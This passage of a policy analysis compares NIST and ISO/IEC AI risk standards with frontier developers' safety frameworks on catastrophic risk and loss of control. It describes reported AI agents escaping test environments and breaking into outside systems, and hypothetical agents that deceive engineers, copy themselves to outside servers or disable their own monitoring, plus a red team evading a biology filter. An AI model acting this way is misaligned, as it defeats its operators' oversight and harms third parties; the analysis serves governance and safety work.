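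The search-engine comparison measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. Tarn's experiment used the same baseline and found a large gain. The CBRN section has no figure for how large a gain would be too much. Its evidence also comes from models that are now more than two years old, so a developer in 2026 cannot use NIST's reassuring conclusion in place of its own tests.

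NIST treats specialised biological and chemical design tools as a separate concern because these AI systems are trained on scientific data and may help with design in ways that text-based models cannot. The section ends by listing two things to monitor, how well AI tools can help somebody plan a CBRN attack and what relevant data and tools a model can access. Monitoring access is sensible because a model becomes more dangerous once somebody connects it to design software.

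Most of the profile consists of suggested actions, which NIST ties to the framework's four functions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) puts the number of actions at over 400, while Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* puts it at more than 200.

They also reflect the priorities of the public working group that NIST consulted, which focused on governance, content provenance (tracing where content came from), pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. Pre-deployment testing is the most relevant to catastrophic risk because it is where a developer would look for dangerous capabilities. Content provenance helps with deepfakes but does very little to reduce the risk from pathogens.

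Under information security, NIST describes lowered barriers to offensive cyber capabilities, including automated discovery and exploitation of weaknesses in software. This is a dangerous capability in the full sense, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent. NIST's definition ranges from phishing emails to "offensive cyber operations" and does not distinguish a nuisance from an attack on a power grid. It also covers attacks on the AI system itself, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), so a company could put all its effort into protecting its own systems and believe it had dealt with the category.

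None of the twelve definitions covers loss of control. The definition of human-AI configuration, which may sound related, concerns people who trust a system too much, distrust it without good reason or become emotionally entangled with it. NIST offers one possible way to group the twelve risks, into technical failures, misuse by people and harms to society, and does not list loss of control under any of them.

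NIST's rule for what to include probably explains the omission. The profile covers risks that had an "existing empirical evidence base" when NIST wrote it, and leaves out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. The CBRN category met that rule even though the research NIST cited found little effect, so it seems that a risk must have been studied to qualify, but need not have harmed anyone. A NIST team applying the same rule today would struggle to call the whole subject speculative because, according to ExecutiveGov, NIST has since helped issue ten voluntary practices for control incidents.

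### The four tests

| Test | AI RMF 1.0 | Generative AI Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Names the catastrophic risk? | Yes, as a general phrase | Yes for CBRN weapons and cyber offence; loss of control is not among the twelve risks |
| Requires an assessment of it? | No; recommends estimating the likelihood and magnitude of identified impacts | No; recommends monitoring CBRN capabilities |
| Sets a limit, or requires the developer to set one? | No; advises organisations to define a reasonable tolerance | No; builds on the user's own tolerance |
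| Ties crossing the limit to an action? | Advises stopping, without defining the point at which to stop | No requirement; the framework's advice to stop still applies |

The bottom row shows the framework's advantage over ISO/IEC 42001, which does not advise developers to stop. ISO/IEC 42001 is stronger on risk limits, because a certified company must document one. A developer that used both would have a documented limit, which it chose itself, and a published reason to halt when a model exceeded it.

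The "yes" for cyber offence is generous, because the profile covers the capability but does not mention mass casualties or comparable damage. A strict reader might mark it as "partial".

### The revision

The deletions ordered by the AI Action Plan most clearly target Govern 3, the category of the Core on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. Map 1.2, which calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context, is another target. Misinformation, also marked for deletion, is part of the profile's information integrity category, but the instruction names only the framework, so it is unclear whether NIST will change the profile too. The instruction does not affect the advice to stop, Map 1.5 or Manage 1.1.

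Public progress on the revision has been slow. NIST (2026) listed a revised framework under "Looking Ahead" in slides for its advisory committee on 27 March. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces a concept note, released on 7 April, for a new profile on critical infrastructure. That profile is for organisations that use AI in the critical infrastructure they run, not for companies that train frontier models. NIST updated its programme page on 30 September 2026 to adopt the term "super intelligence", but did not mention a revised framework there. No draft of the revision had come to light by early October 2026.

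As of August 2026, the online edition still had the 2023 wording, including NIST's statement that the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance. A revision lets NIST change more than the White House asked for, in either direction. The version number should roughly indicate how much has changed, because NIST would label a minor revision 1.1 and a major one 2.0. NIST has also committed to a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028.

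## Has NIST covered dangerous capabilities and loss of control in other documents?

NIST has covered both subjects in documents separate from its AI Risk Management Framework. Its draft guidelines on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, describe how a developer can look for dangerous capabilities before, during and after training. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices concerning AI agents that break the limits their operators set. Both documents are voluntary and leave the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

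### The draft guidelines on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, a centre that NIST set up under President Biden, wrote NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It released a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The second draft defines a dual-use foundation model as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or would after easy changes, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition includes three examples: helping non-experts make or use CBRN weapons, automating powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception.

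Evading human control is the capability that matters most for loss of control, but the rest of the draft addresses only deliberate misuse by people, and a footnote excludes accidental harms to public safety. Suppose a model built by Tarn, the hypothetical developer, deceived its engineers and copied itself to an outside server with nobody directing it. The guidelines would not cover this event, even though the model would fit the definition.

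The institute sets out seven objectives, in this order:

1. *Identify potential misuse risk.* Before training, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do by studying similar models already in use. It writes "threat profiles" of who might misuse the model, how, and with what harm, and estimates the likelihood and impact of each.
2. *Plan to manage misuse risk.* The developer matches each expected capability to safeguards and plans what to do if later tests show that the safeguards are too weak.
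3. *Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.* This covers theft of the model's weights by outsiders or staff.
4. *Measure misuse risk.* The developer tests the model's capabilities during and after training, and tests whether attackers can get past the safeguards.
5. *Mitigate misuse risk before deployment.* The developer adds safeguards, assesses the residual risk and decides how, or whether, to release.
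6. *Monitor and respond to misuse.*
7. *Disclose misuse risk management practices*, for example in regular public reports.

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the draft recommends that developers consider specific attackers before the model exists. Appendices apply the draft's objectives to chemical and biological misuse and to cyber attacks. Its testing advice is much more detailed than anything in the framework's Core, and following it would have changed Tarn's biology experiment.

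Tarn gave its graduates the ordinary model. The institute advises developers to get the best performance they can from a model during tests, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrow subject). If Tarn does this and 14 of the 20 graduates now write workable plans, their success rate is 70%, and the gain over web search rises from 35 percentage points to 50. The institute also recommends using a red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Tarn's red team rewords the blocked biology questions and gets past the filter in an afternoon. In the earlier version of the example, Tarn learned about that weakness from its users after release.

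Tarn could still release the model, because the attack scores 5 on its grid, far below the limit of 15. If a developer can't manage the risk adequately, the institute recommends that it decide whether to modify or delay deployment. The developer should also document why it concluded that the risks were within its own tolerance.

The institute suggests leaving a "margin of safety" between estimated and real risk, with a larger margin for severe or uncertain harms. If Tarn multiplies its experts' estimate of 1 in 500 a year by five, the chance becomes 1 in 100 and the expected deaths rise from 100 a year to 500. On Tarn's grid, the likelihood score goes from 1 to 2, so the risk scores 2 × 5 = 10. That is still acceptable because Tarn has kept the same lax limit, although its evidence is much better than before.

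### Whether the draft asks for limits in advance

The draft does not recommend that developers set a risk threshold or a capability threshold before training or release. Practice 2.1 comes close, since the developer matches expected capabilities to safeguards and records the criteria it used. Tarn could record that it will not release any model with a gain above 10 percentage points until a red team has failed to break the filter for a month. That rule would be a capability threshold, and Tarn would have set it before knowing the test results, when it had less reason to weaken the rule.

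On how much risk to accept, the institute recommends only that developers consider risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances", which may reflect legal obligations. It allows a developer to revise its safeguards when the factors behind its tolerance change, and gives an increase in expected benefits as an example. The draft doesn't specify whose benefits count. A developer that came to expect greater benefits from its model could therefore justify accepting more risk to the public, when commercial pressure to release is probably strongest.

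The institute's clearest advice to stop development concerns theft. Some models are safe only while their weights stay secret, and the institute recommends that developers build such models only once they have sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access. If that risk rises, the developer should "adjust or halt further development" until it has the problem under control. This advice applies during training and is firmer than the advice on release, but the developer still judges whether it has reduced the risk enough.

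NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. The January 2025 text was a draft for a second round of public comment, and it cited President Biden's Executive Order 14110 as part of its basis. President Trump revoked that order the same month. Developers can still follow the draft, and many probably should because its guidance is good, but a customer or regulator would have difficulty holding a company to a draft.

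### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as a turn away from "safety". The centre's remit also changed. NIST AI 800-1 dealt with harm to public safety and national security, whereas NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) describe CAISI as helping with testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems".

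In 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This was mostly a change of wording to comply with the executive order on the term "super intelligence".

The US AI Safety Institute drafted guidelines that left out loss of control. After it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it helped write the first NIST guidance that addresses agents acting against their operators' limits. Work on loss of control therefore seems to have continued as a matter of security, despite the removal of "safety" from the centre's name. On the public evidence, work on a finished document about misuse has lapsed.

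### The October 2026 practices

The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. As background, The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that several frontier developers said over the summer that their models had escaped test environments. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, names incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including a July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face.

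The agencies define a control incident broadly, as a significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's limits. These limits can be "explicit or implicit", so an agent can break one that nobody wrote down. An incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

The press statement from the NSA (2026) describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that disabled its own monitoring inside a sealed test environment might not meet that description, though it would meet the definition in the practices. A developer that wants early warning of loss of control should use the wording in the practices, because it can learn from incidents in a sealed environment before they cause real-world harm.

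An action counts as uninstructed if nobody directed that action, even if someone set the goal it serves. Suppose Tarn tells an agent to find the weak points in a copy of a hospital network. The agent leaves the test environment and breaks into a real supplier's server because it expects to find useful passwords there. Tarn never directed the break-in, so it was uninstructed and this is a control incident. If a criminal had planted the instruction to attack the supplier in a web page that the agent read, the damage would be the same, but the agencies would count the action as instructed and would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident.

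The split makes sense because a hijacked agent needs protection against attackers, which existing cybersecurity guidance already covers, while an agent that goes beyond its task unprompted may have a training flaw that would show up again elsewhere. The agencies also note that a single event can be both a control incident, where the AI system is the source of the trouble, and a cybersecurity incident, where a system or its information is the target.

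Parnes, an executive at a security vendor, criticises the definition's exclusions and argues that the guidance leaves victims exposed. That seems partly unfair, since National Law Review reports that the practices include notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with their responders. But the practices are voluntary, so the supplier in the example would have to hope that Tarn follows them.

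The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They ask developers to report near-misses voluntarily to CAISSI and the NSA. This could be one of the more valuable parts of the document because, with no catastrophic loss of control to learn from, a record of smaller failures would at least show whether they are becoming more frequent.

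### Who should use them, and who decides on a run

The practices are intended for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, and may also suit companies that deploy such agents. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as singling out the newest agents before release, when they have "reduced safeguards", and other high-risk systems that the public cannot use. These include models that only the developer's own staff use, which the framework's condition on remaining risk may not cover.

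The developer should carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run, evaluation or deployment, though one assessment can cover several runs. The activity should start, or resume after an incident, only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. If agents resume work after an incident, the developer should document the decision and the residual risk it accepted.

The October practices call for a decision from senior people earlier than ISO/IEC 42001 does. At Tarn, the head of product accepted the residual risk of a finished model. Under the October practices, Tarn's top executives would have to approve the training run, and approve it again after an escape. A chief executive who has just read about a break-in at a supplier may ask harder questions than a head of product with a launch date.

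But "satisfied" is a weak standard for a safety rule, because it refers to a state of mind and the agencies attach no level of risk to it. Two developers could see the same agent escape from the same type of test, and one might stop work for three months and the other for three hours. Both would have followed the recommendation as long as their leaders were satisfied. There is no shared scale for comparing the two cases, because the agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work.

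The recommendation would work much better if leadership wrote down a limit in advance. The practices also call for independent outside auditors to assess a developer's controls and monitoring. An auditor can check whether a company kept to a written limit, but cannot audit satisfaction.

### Planned guidance and the consortium

The October practices grew out of a larger plan. On 14 May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and NIST Internal Report 8621 gives the findings and next steps. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its core guidance on responding to computer security incidents. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

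Part B matters most for this question. A cyber incident guide normally starts from a breached system, but an AI model can help with a biological attack without being breached or malfunctioning. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for the workshop, outlines planned work on misuse and malfunction that harms national security or public safety. If NIST gives Part B the same scope, one of its core documents would address both severe misuse and loss of control. But NIST has set no deadlines and has committed only to considering Part B.

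Incident response is also limited as a safeguard against catastrophic risk because it mostly begins after something has gone wrong. Workshop participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may move faster than human responders can react. An organization can manage a late response to a stolen password, but it cannot recall a released pathogen.

In 2024 NIST founded the AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations that grew to about 280 members. In 2026 it became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with a new scope and six task groups. One of them works on chemical and biological security, so NIST is still working on the subject of the first risk in the Generative AI Profile. Another, Task Group 8, covers agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, and ExecutiveGov reports that its members gave feedback on the October practices.

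The consortium is hard to credit with much beyond that. FedScoop noted that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments since its founding. Task Group 8 has at least contributed to a published document. The chemical and biological group may be doing useful work, but developers can't follow unpublished guidance.

Two other NIST projects deal with related topics but do not cover dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The *Cyber SI Profile*, a draft formerly called the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and defence with AI. It treats all three as sources of risk to an organisation's own operations. The planned critical infrastructure profile is meant for possible victims of an AI-enabled attack.

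### The four tests

| Test | NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | October 2026 practices |
|---|---|---|
| Names the catastrophic risk? | Yes for CBRN weapons and cyber attacks; leaves out loss of control | Partly; defines control incidents, which are less severe than loss of control |
| Requires an assessment of it? | No; recommends detailed assessment before training and before release | No; recommends a risk assessment before runs and deployments |
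| Sets a limit, or requires the developer to set one? | No; refers to the developer's own tolerance | No; relies on leadership being satisfied |
| Ties crossing the limit to an action? | No; recommends considering a change or delay to release, and halting development if the risk of theft rises | No limit to cross; recommends shutting agents down after an incident and restarting only with leadership's approval |

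The two documents cover much of the missing subject matter. A developer that followed both would look for dangerous capabilities before training, attack its own safeguards, and have a plan for an agent that escapes its limits. No clause of ISO/IEC 42001 would lead it to do all this. The bottom row for the October practices is also better than it looks, because an escape can be observed and so leaves less room for argument than a probability does. But the escape trigger comes after control has already failed once.

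They do far less to close the gap in obligation. NIST AI 800-1 refers readers to the AI Risk Management Framework, but the framework dates from 2023 and does not use either document. A company can therefore truthfully tell a customer that it uses NIST's framework without ever having written a threat profile or assessed the risk of a training run. A contract that names only the framework would not require the company to follow the other two documents.

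That could change without any action by NIST. National Law Review expects the October practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. This seems plausible for control incidents, where the text is final and carries the names of three agencies, but much less likely for the misuse guidelines, which are still a draft.

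Two days before the agencies published the practices, Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that Senators Cantwell and Rounds had urged the administration to mandate federal AI safety standards and independent testing. A mandate would make the assessments compulsory but would not by itself set a limit.

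## What have researchers found when they compared the standards with frontier AI practice?

ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST documents leave each developer to choose its own limits. The leading frontier developers have published theirs, and several groups of researchers have compared what the companies wrote with the standards. They found that the companies name particular dangerous capabilities and say what they will do about them, but seldom estimate how likely or severe the harm would be. They also found that the ISO and ISO/IEC documents call for that estimate but name none of the capabilities.

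### What the companies have published

Anthropic calls its frontier safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. A typical framework lists a few catastrophic risks, such as CBRN weapons and cyber attacks, and sets one or more capability thresholds for each. It describes the tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold and the safeguards the company will apply if it has. It also covers who makes the decisions and what the company will make public. If Tarn, the hypothetical developer, published its rule against releasing any model with a gain above 10 percentage points, that rule would be the core of such a framework.

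In May 2024, governments and companies endorsed the idea of frontier safety frameworks in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at the AI Seoul Summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published frameworks after the summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these frameworks as the most detailed voluntary risk management that organisations currently use, but notes that they do not yet fully align with international risk management standards.

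### The Oxford comparison

The most detailed comparison is *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025), a memo by 23 authors led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. It compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices. The researchers chose these companies because their frameworks were among the most established, not because they thought them the best.

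They mostly set aside ISO/IEC 42001, reasoning that it governs how a company runs its processes overall, and they mention NIST's work only in passing. Their criticisms of "standards" therefore apply in full to ISO/IEC 23894 but only partly to ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's work.

*Governance.* ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 make top management accountable for managing risk and assign a separate oversight body to check that it does. They also stress that the people responsible need enough resources, which most of the companies address vaguely or not at all. The companies are more specific about who does the work. For example, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group.

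The companies also go further than the standards on incident reporting and outside testing. Microsoft and Anthropic have procedures for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly cover. OpenAI provides for outsiders to evaluate its models and stress-test its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues consider such testing crucial for frontier AI but say that risk management standards rarely include it. The gap is narrower in the documents that the memo leaves aside. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on communicating incidents to users (A.8.4), although a company can exclude the control if it gives a reason, and NIST's Generative AI Profile recommends independent outside evaluation.

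*Identification.* The standards describe how to look for risks but don't list any, while most of the companies list specific risks and say little about how to find others. Under ISO 31000, staff should consider the sources of risk, possible events, who could be harmed and the limits of their own knowledge. A team at Tarn might follow this advice and never think of a biological attack. A team that used only a company's list would test for one but could miss a danger that nobody had thought to include. Meta is a partial exception because it holds workshops with outside experts to look for new threats.

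OpenAI's criteria for including a risk require it to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Requiring measurability could exclude a risk that nobody yet knows how to measure, although the condition makes sense for a company that intends to act on test results. Loss of control is more likely to be excluded this way than biological misuse, because it has no equivalent of the test in which researchers give graduates a planning task and mark their answers.

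*Criteria.* The companies seldom explain why they set a threshold where they did. Anthropic was among the most explicit, saying it loosely modelled its levels on the US government's biosafety levels, the rules for handling dangerous organisms in laboratories. OpenAI has "high" and "critical" levels, while Amazon uses a single threshold for each risk. An outsider cannot tell whether a "high" for cyber attacks is as dangerous as a "high" for biology, because the companies rarely connect either to a likelihood and a severity.

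*Analysis.* The companies rely mainly on model evaluations, which test what a model can do. Some use a quick early check that triggers a fuller one, a feature that general risk standards rarely include. Microsoft looks for leading indicators of a dangerous capability and tests in depth only if it finds them. Tarn could do the same by giving every new version of its model a short biology quiz and running the 40-person experiment only if the model scores above 60%.

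A rule in ISO 14971 could help frontier AI developers. It lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar medical device only after systematically checking how the differences between the devices could affect the danger. Meta and Anthropic also compare new models with earlier or similar ones, but Ziosi and colleagues could not establish whether either company makes such a check.

### From a test score to a risk

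The most serious gap Ziosi and colleagues found in the companies' frameworks is that most don't explain how the companies get from test results to an estimate of risk. Under the standards, a developer that has tested a model should then work out how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

Tarn shows what the missing step involves. Its experts put the chance of a catastrophic biological attack at 1 in 500 a year, and they might have reached that figure as follows (all the numbers are invented):

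- The chance that a capable group attempts an attack in a given year is 1 in 25.
- The group uses Tarn's model, so its plan is workable 55% of the time, as in the experiment.
- A group with a workable plan succeeds in everything else, such as getting materials and equipment, 1 time in 11.

Multiplying these gives 1/25 × 0.55 × 1/11, or 1 in 500. If the group had only web search, the middle figure would be 20% and the result about 1 in 1,375. The model's marginal risk is the difference, about 1 in 790 a year.

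Tarn's experiment supplied only the 55% and the 20%. The other two numbers depend on attackers, laboratories and police work, and a capability threshold does not include them. If the experts had put the chance of an attempt at 1 in 250, the yearly risk would have fallen to 1 in 5,000 with the same model and test results.

The companies have a reasonable defence, because the two outside numbers are little better than guesses. A developer that relied on them could justify almost any level of risk by choosing optimistic values, whereas a rule about the 35-point gain is harder to manipulate. But without an estimate of the whole chain, nobody can tell whether a 35-point gain is a small problem or an intolerable one, and a company can't justify a limit of 10 points over one of 20.

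### What happens after a threshold

The companies do much better at specifying action. ISO 31000 lists possible decisions, while Meta tied its thresholds directly to three outcomes: stopping development, not releasing, or releasing. Anthropic attached safety and security measures to each of its capability thresholds. On paper, these frameworks name the catastrophic risk and tie crossing a limit to an action, and ISO/IEC 42001 does neither.

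Unlike most of the frameworks, Guide 51 calls for evaluating the risk again after adding safeguards, which separates the choice of safeguards from the decision to release. Microsoft was one of the few companies that compared the evaluations from before and after. Tarn did not, and a second evaluation might have shown that its filter was easy to evade.

The companies list safeguards such as fine-tuning, filters against misuse and staged release, which Ziosi and colleagues rarely found in standards such as ISO/IEC 23894. But with rare exceptions such as OpenAI, the companies don't explain how they will carry out these safeguards or judge whether they are sufficient. Microsoft would also consider whether a model's marginal benefits outweigh the residual risk, which gives the company room to accept more risk for a more useful product.

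These findings describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025, and companies revise them. The memo reliably shows what kinds of gaps existed then, but it may not reflect any one company's current rules.

### How the companies scored

In a similar comparison by SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published their reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted every other company's best practices would have scored 54%.

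| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from combining the best practices of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The best current practice is weakest in analysis and evaluation, which agrees with the Oxford memo. A company could fix much of its governance by copying its competitors, but there is not yet a good example to copy for judging from test results whether a risk is acceptable.

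Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. This result matters a great deal for the standards, because ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework depend on the developer to supply the limit, and the twelve developers had not published a precise one. (A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 must have written down some risk criteria, but it need not publish them.)

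The frameworks were also weak on loss of control. The companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply, and most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover an agent that resists shutdown either, so combining it with a typical 2025 framework would not have helped much with this risk.

ISO/IEC 42001 could help with governance. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal audit. An internal auditor at Tarn could not overrule the head of product, but could report to senior management that Tarn had raised its limit from 10 points to 40 points one week before a release.

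Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not do what its written commitments say, that they scored whether a commitment existed and not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. A company with careful staff but a vague document would score badly. They also scored the companies against SaferAI's own proposal, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), so a low score partly reflects disagreement with SaferAI about what a framework should contain.

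### Open problems

The memo's lead author and a partly different team took a broader approach in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in April 2026. Ziosi and colleagues took five stages of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and reviewed the literature on each. They recorded the questions that remain unresolved and who is best placed to answer them, and sorted the questions into three types:

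- *Lack of scientific or technical consensus.* For example, researchers have not agreed how to design tests that stay valid as models become more capable.
- *Misalignment with established risk management.* Developers use capability as a stand-in for risk, which makes it hard to connect their criteria to actual harm.
- *Shortcomings in implementation.* Experts broadly agree on what to do, but organisations don't do it well. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, for instance.

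The last example is directly relevant to ISO/IEC 42001, because clause 6.1.4 requires a developer to consider foreseeable misuse. Companies commonly meet this requirement with a paragraph of general wording, which will not identify the risk of a biological attack.

Ziosi and colleagues list ten open problems in the planning stage, where an organisation sets its risk criteria. They class five as misalignment and five as poor implementation, and none as a lack of scientific consensus. They attribute five of the eleven problems in risk analysis to a lack of consensus. If they are right, immature science is a fair excuse for poor measurements but a much weaker one for having no risk criteria. The classification is a judgement, though, and they describe their list as illustrative, not exhaustive.

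Marginal risk is one of the planning problems. Developers compare their models with different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. Suppose Tarn changes its rule so that no model may raise the success rate on the biology task by more than 10 points over its predecessor. The success rate is 20% with web search, and 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% with Tarn's next four models. Each model passes, but the last is 40 points above web search. Comparisons with competitors' models can have the same effect across an industry. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk in this way.

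*Open Problems* also applies Guide 51's order of preference for safeguards to AI. The guide puts inherently safe design first, then guards, then information for users, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. For a language model, the closest equivalent to inherently safe design is leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that this can work for complex scientific knowledge, which is encouraging for biological risk. It does not appear to work for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Tarn's filter is a guard, so it ranks lower under Guide 51, and the red team got past it in an afternoon.

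### Are these standards for narrow AI?

The scope clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not support the claim by Ziosi and colleagues that both documents primarily address narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task. ISO says on its website that ISO/IEC 42001 is for various AI applications and contexts, and ISO/IEC 23894 is for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI (ISO/IEC, 2023).

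The drafters were also aware of the distinction between general and narrow AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), the committee's vocabulary standard, has a clause on it. The committee could have limited the other two documents to narrow systems but did not.

The claim is much better supported as a description of the documents' contents. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, argue that conventional risk standards assume a specific intended use, which general-purpose models often lack. ISO/IEC 42001 makes that assumption when it requires an organisation to determine risks according to a system's domain and intended use.

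The timing also supports the claim. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a little over two months before ISO/IEC 23894 was published and just over a year before ISO/IEC 42001. Pouget and Zuhdi estimate that standards usually take about three years to develop, which means much of the drafting must have happened before ChatGPT's release. ISO/IEC has since drafted a generative AI amendment to its vocabulary standard, and voting closed in November 2025. New definitions would help, but they would not add a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities.

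ISO/IEC 42001 therefore applies to frontier developers, although most of the guidance is about other kinds of system. Explicitly excluding frontier developers would have been safer in one respect, because customers could not then mistake a certificate for evidence that a developer had dealt with mass-casualty risks.

### How precise a standard can be

Pouget and Zuhdi's March 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is one of the few assessments that cover ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST framework together. They found that all three call for an organisation to document consequences and decide what risk is acceptable, but give no meaningful guidance on how to do so. They describe these steps as requirements, although the documents only recommend them. The article focused on risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy, but nothing in the three documents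 makes these steps easier for catastrophic risk.

Their comparison with medical testing shows what a precise standard looks like. For tests that diagnose HIV, the European Commission has specified how many experiments to run, whether experts or laypeople should carry out the test, what to record and what results a test must achieve. Laboratories that followed those rules would reach much the same verdict on the same product. ISO/IEC 23894 is less specific, so developers could follow it and still run completely different experiments on the same model, or no experiments at all.

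Pouget and Zuhdi also cite a study of eight promising AI standards by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research body. The study rated all eight as middling or poor in maturity and level of detail. It was done before most of the current standards had been in use for long, and it provides little information about catastrophic risk in particular.

The difficulty of writing precise rules for frontier models partly excuses the standards committees. Engineers can check conventional software part by part, but they have to judge a machine-learning system mostly by testing it, and good test results don't guarantee good behaviour in new situations. Precise rules could also go out of date quickly. Pouget and Zuhdi say that updating a standard often takes more than five years, and they suggest technical reports as a faster option.

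### How much weight the comparisons can bear

All of these studies analyse documents, so they don't show whether developers do what the documents say. None compares the safety records of developers that do and don't follow a standard, or shows that higher-scoring frameworks prevent more harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have done little to check whether developers comply with their own frameworks, in part because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised audit exists.

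The studies are also less independent than they look. Ziosi is the lead author of both the memo and *Open Problems*, and at least three other people worked on both. Zuhdi, a regulatory consultant, co-wrote the Carnegie article and the memo. The studies' agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they had no contributors in common.

Several of the critics also belong to organisations that have their own proposals. Three of the memo's authors were from SaferAI, and *Open Problems* has authors from SaferAI and from the UC Berkeley centre that produced a profile for general-purpose AI. People who have written an alternative are more likely to find the existing standards inadequate. But the memo also has authors from the AI Standards Hub and Canada's national standards body, the Standards Council of Canada, and they have less reason to criticise standards.

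These interests hardly affect the factual findings, because anyone with a copy of ISO 31000 can check whether it covers incident reporting, but they matter more for the recommendations. The memo proposes new risk management standards for frontier AI that combine the rigour of ISO's process with the companies' thresholds and triggers. Developers might reply that such standards would lock in today's testing methods for years, but nobody from the five companies co-wrote the memo to make that case.

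## Why do the standards set no risk tolerance, and could one be set?

The committees behind the ISO/IEC documents and the NIST framework had fair reasons not to set numerical risk thresholds. Those reasons are strong for most users of the standards but weaker for frontier developers, whose worst failures would mostly hurt other people. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power set numerical limits on that kind of harm. A frontier developer could also work to such a limit, although its probability estimates would be far less reliable than an aircraft engineer's.

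### The case for leaving tolerance to the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 has to suit both a two-person firm that sells an appointment-booking app and a company that trains frontier models. These companies need different limits, such as one on double bookings for the app firm and one on deaths per year for the frontier developer. A committee that wants one text for both has little choice but to let each organization set its own. NIST gives a similar reason for not prescribing a risk tolerance in its framework.

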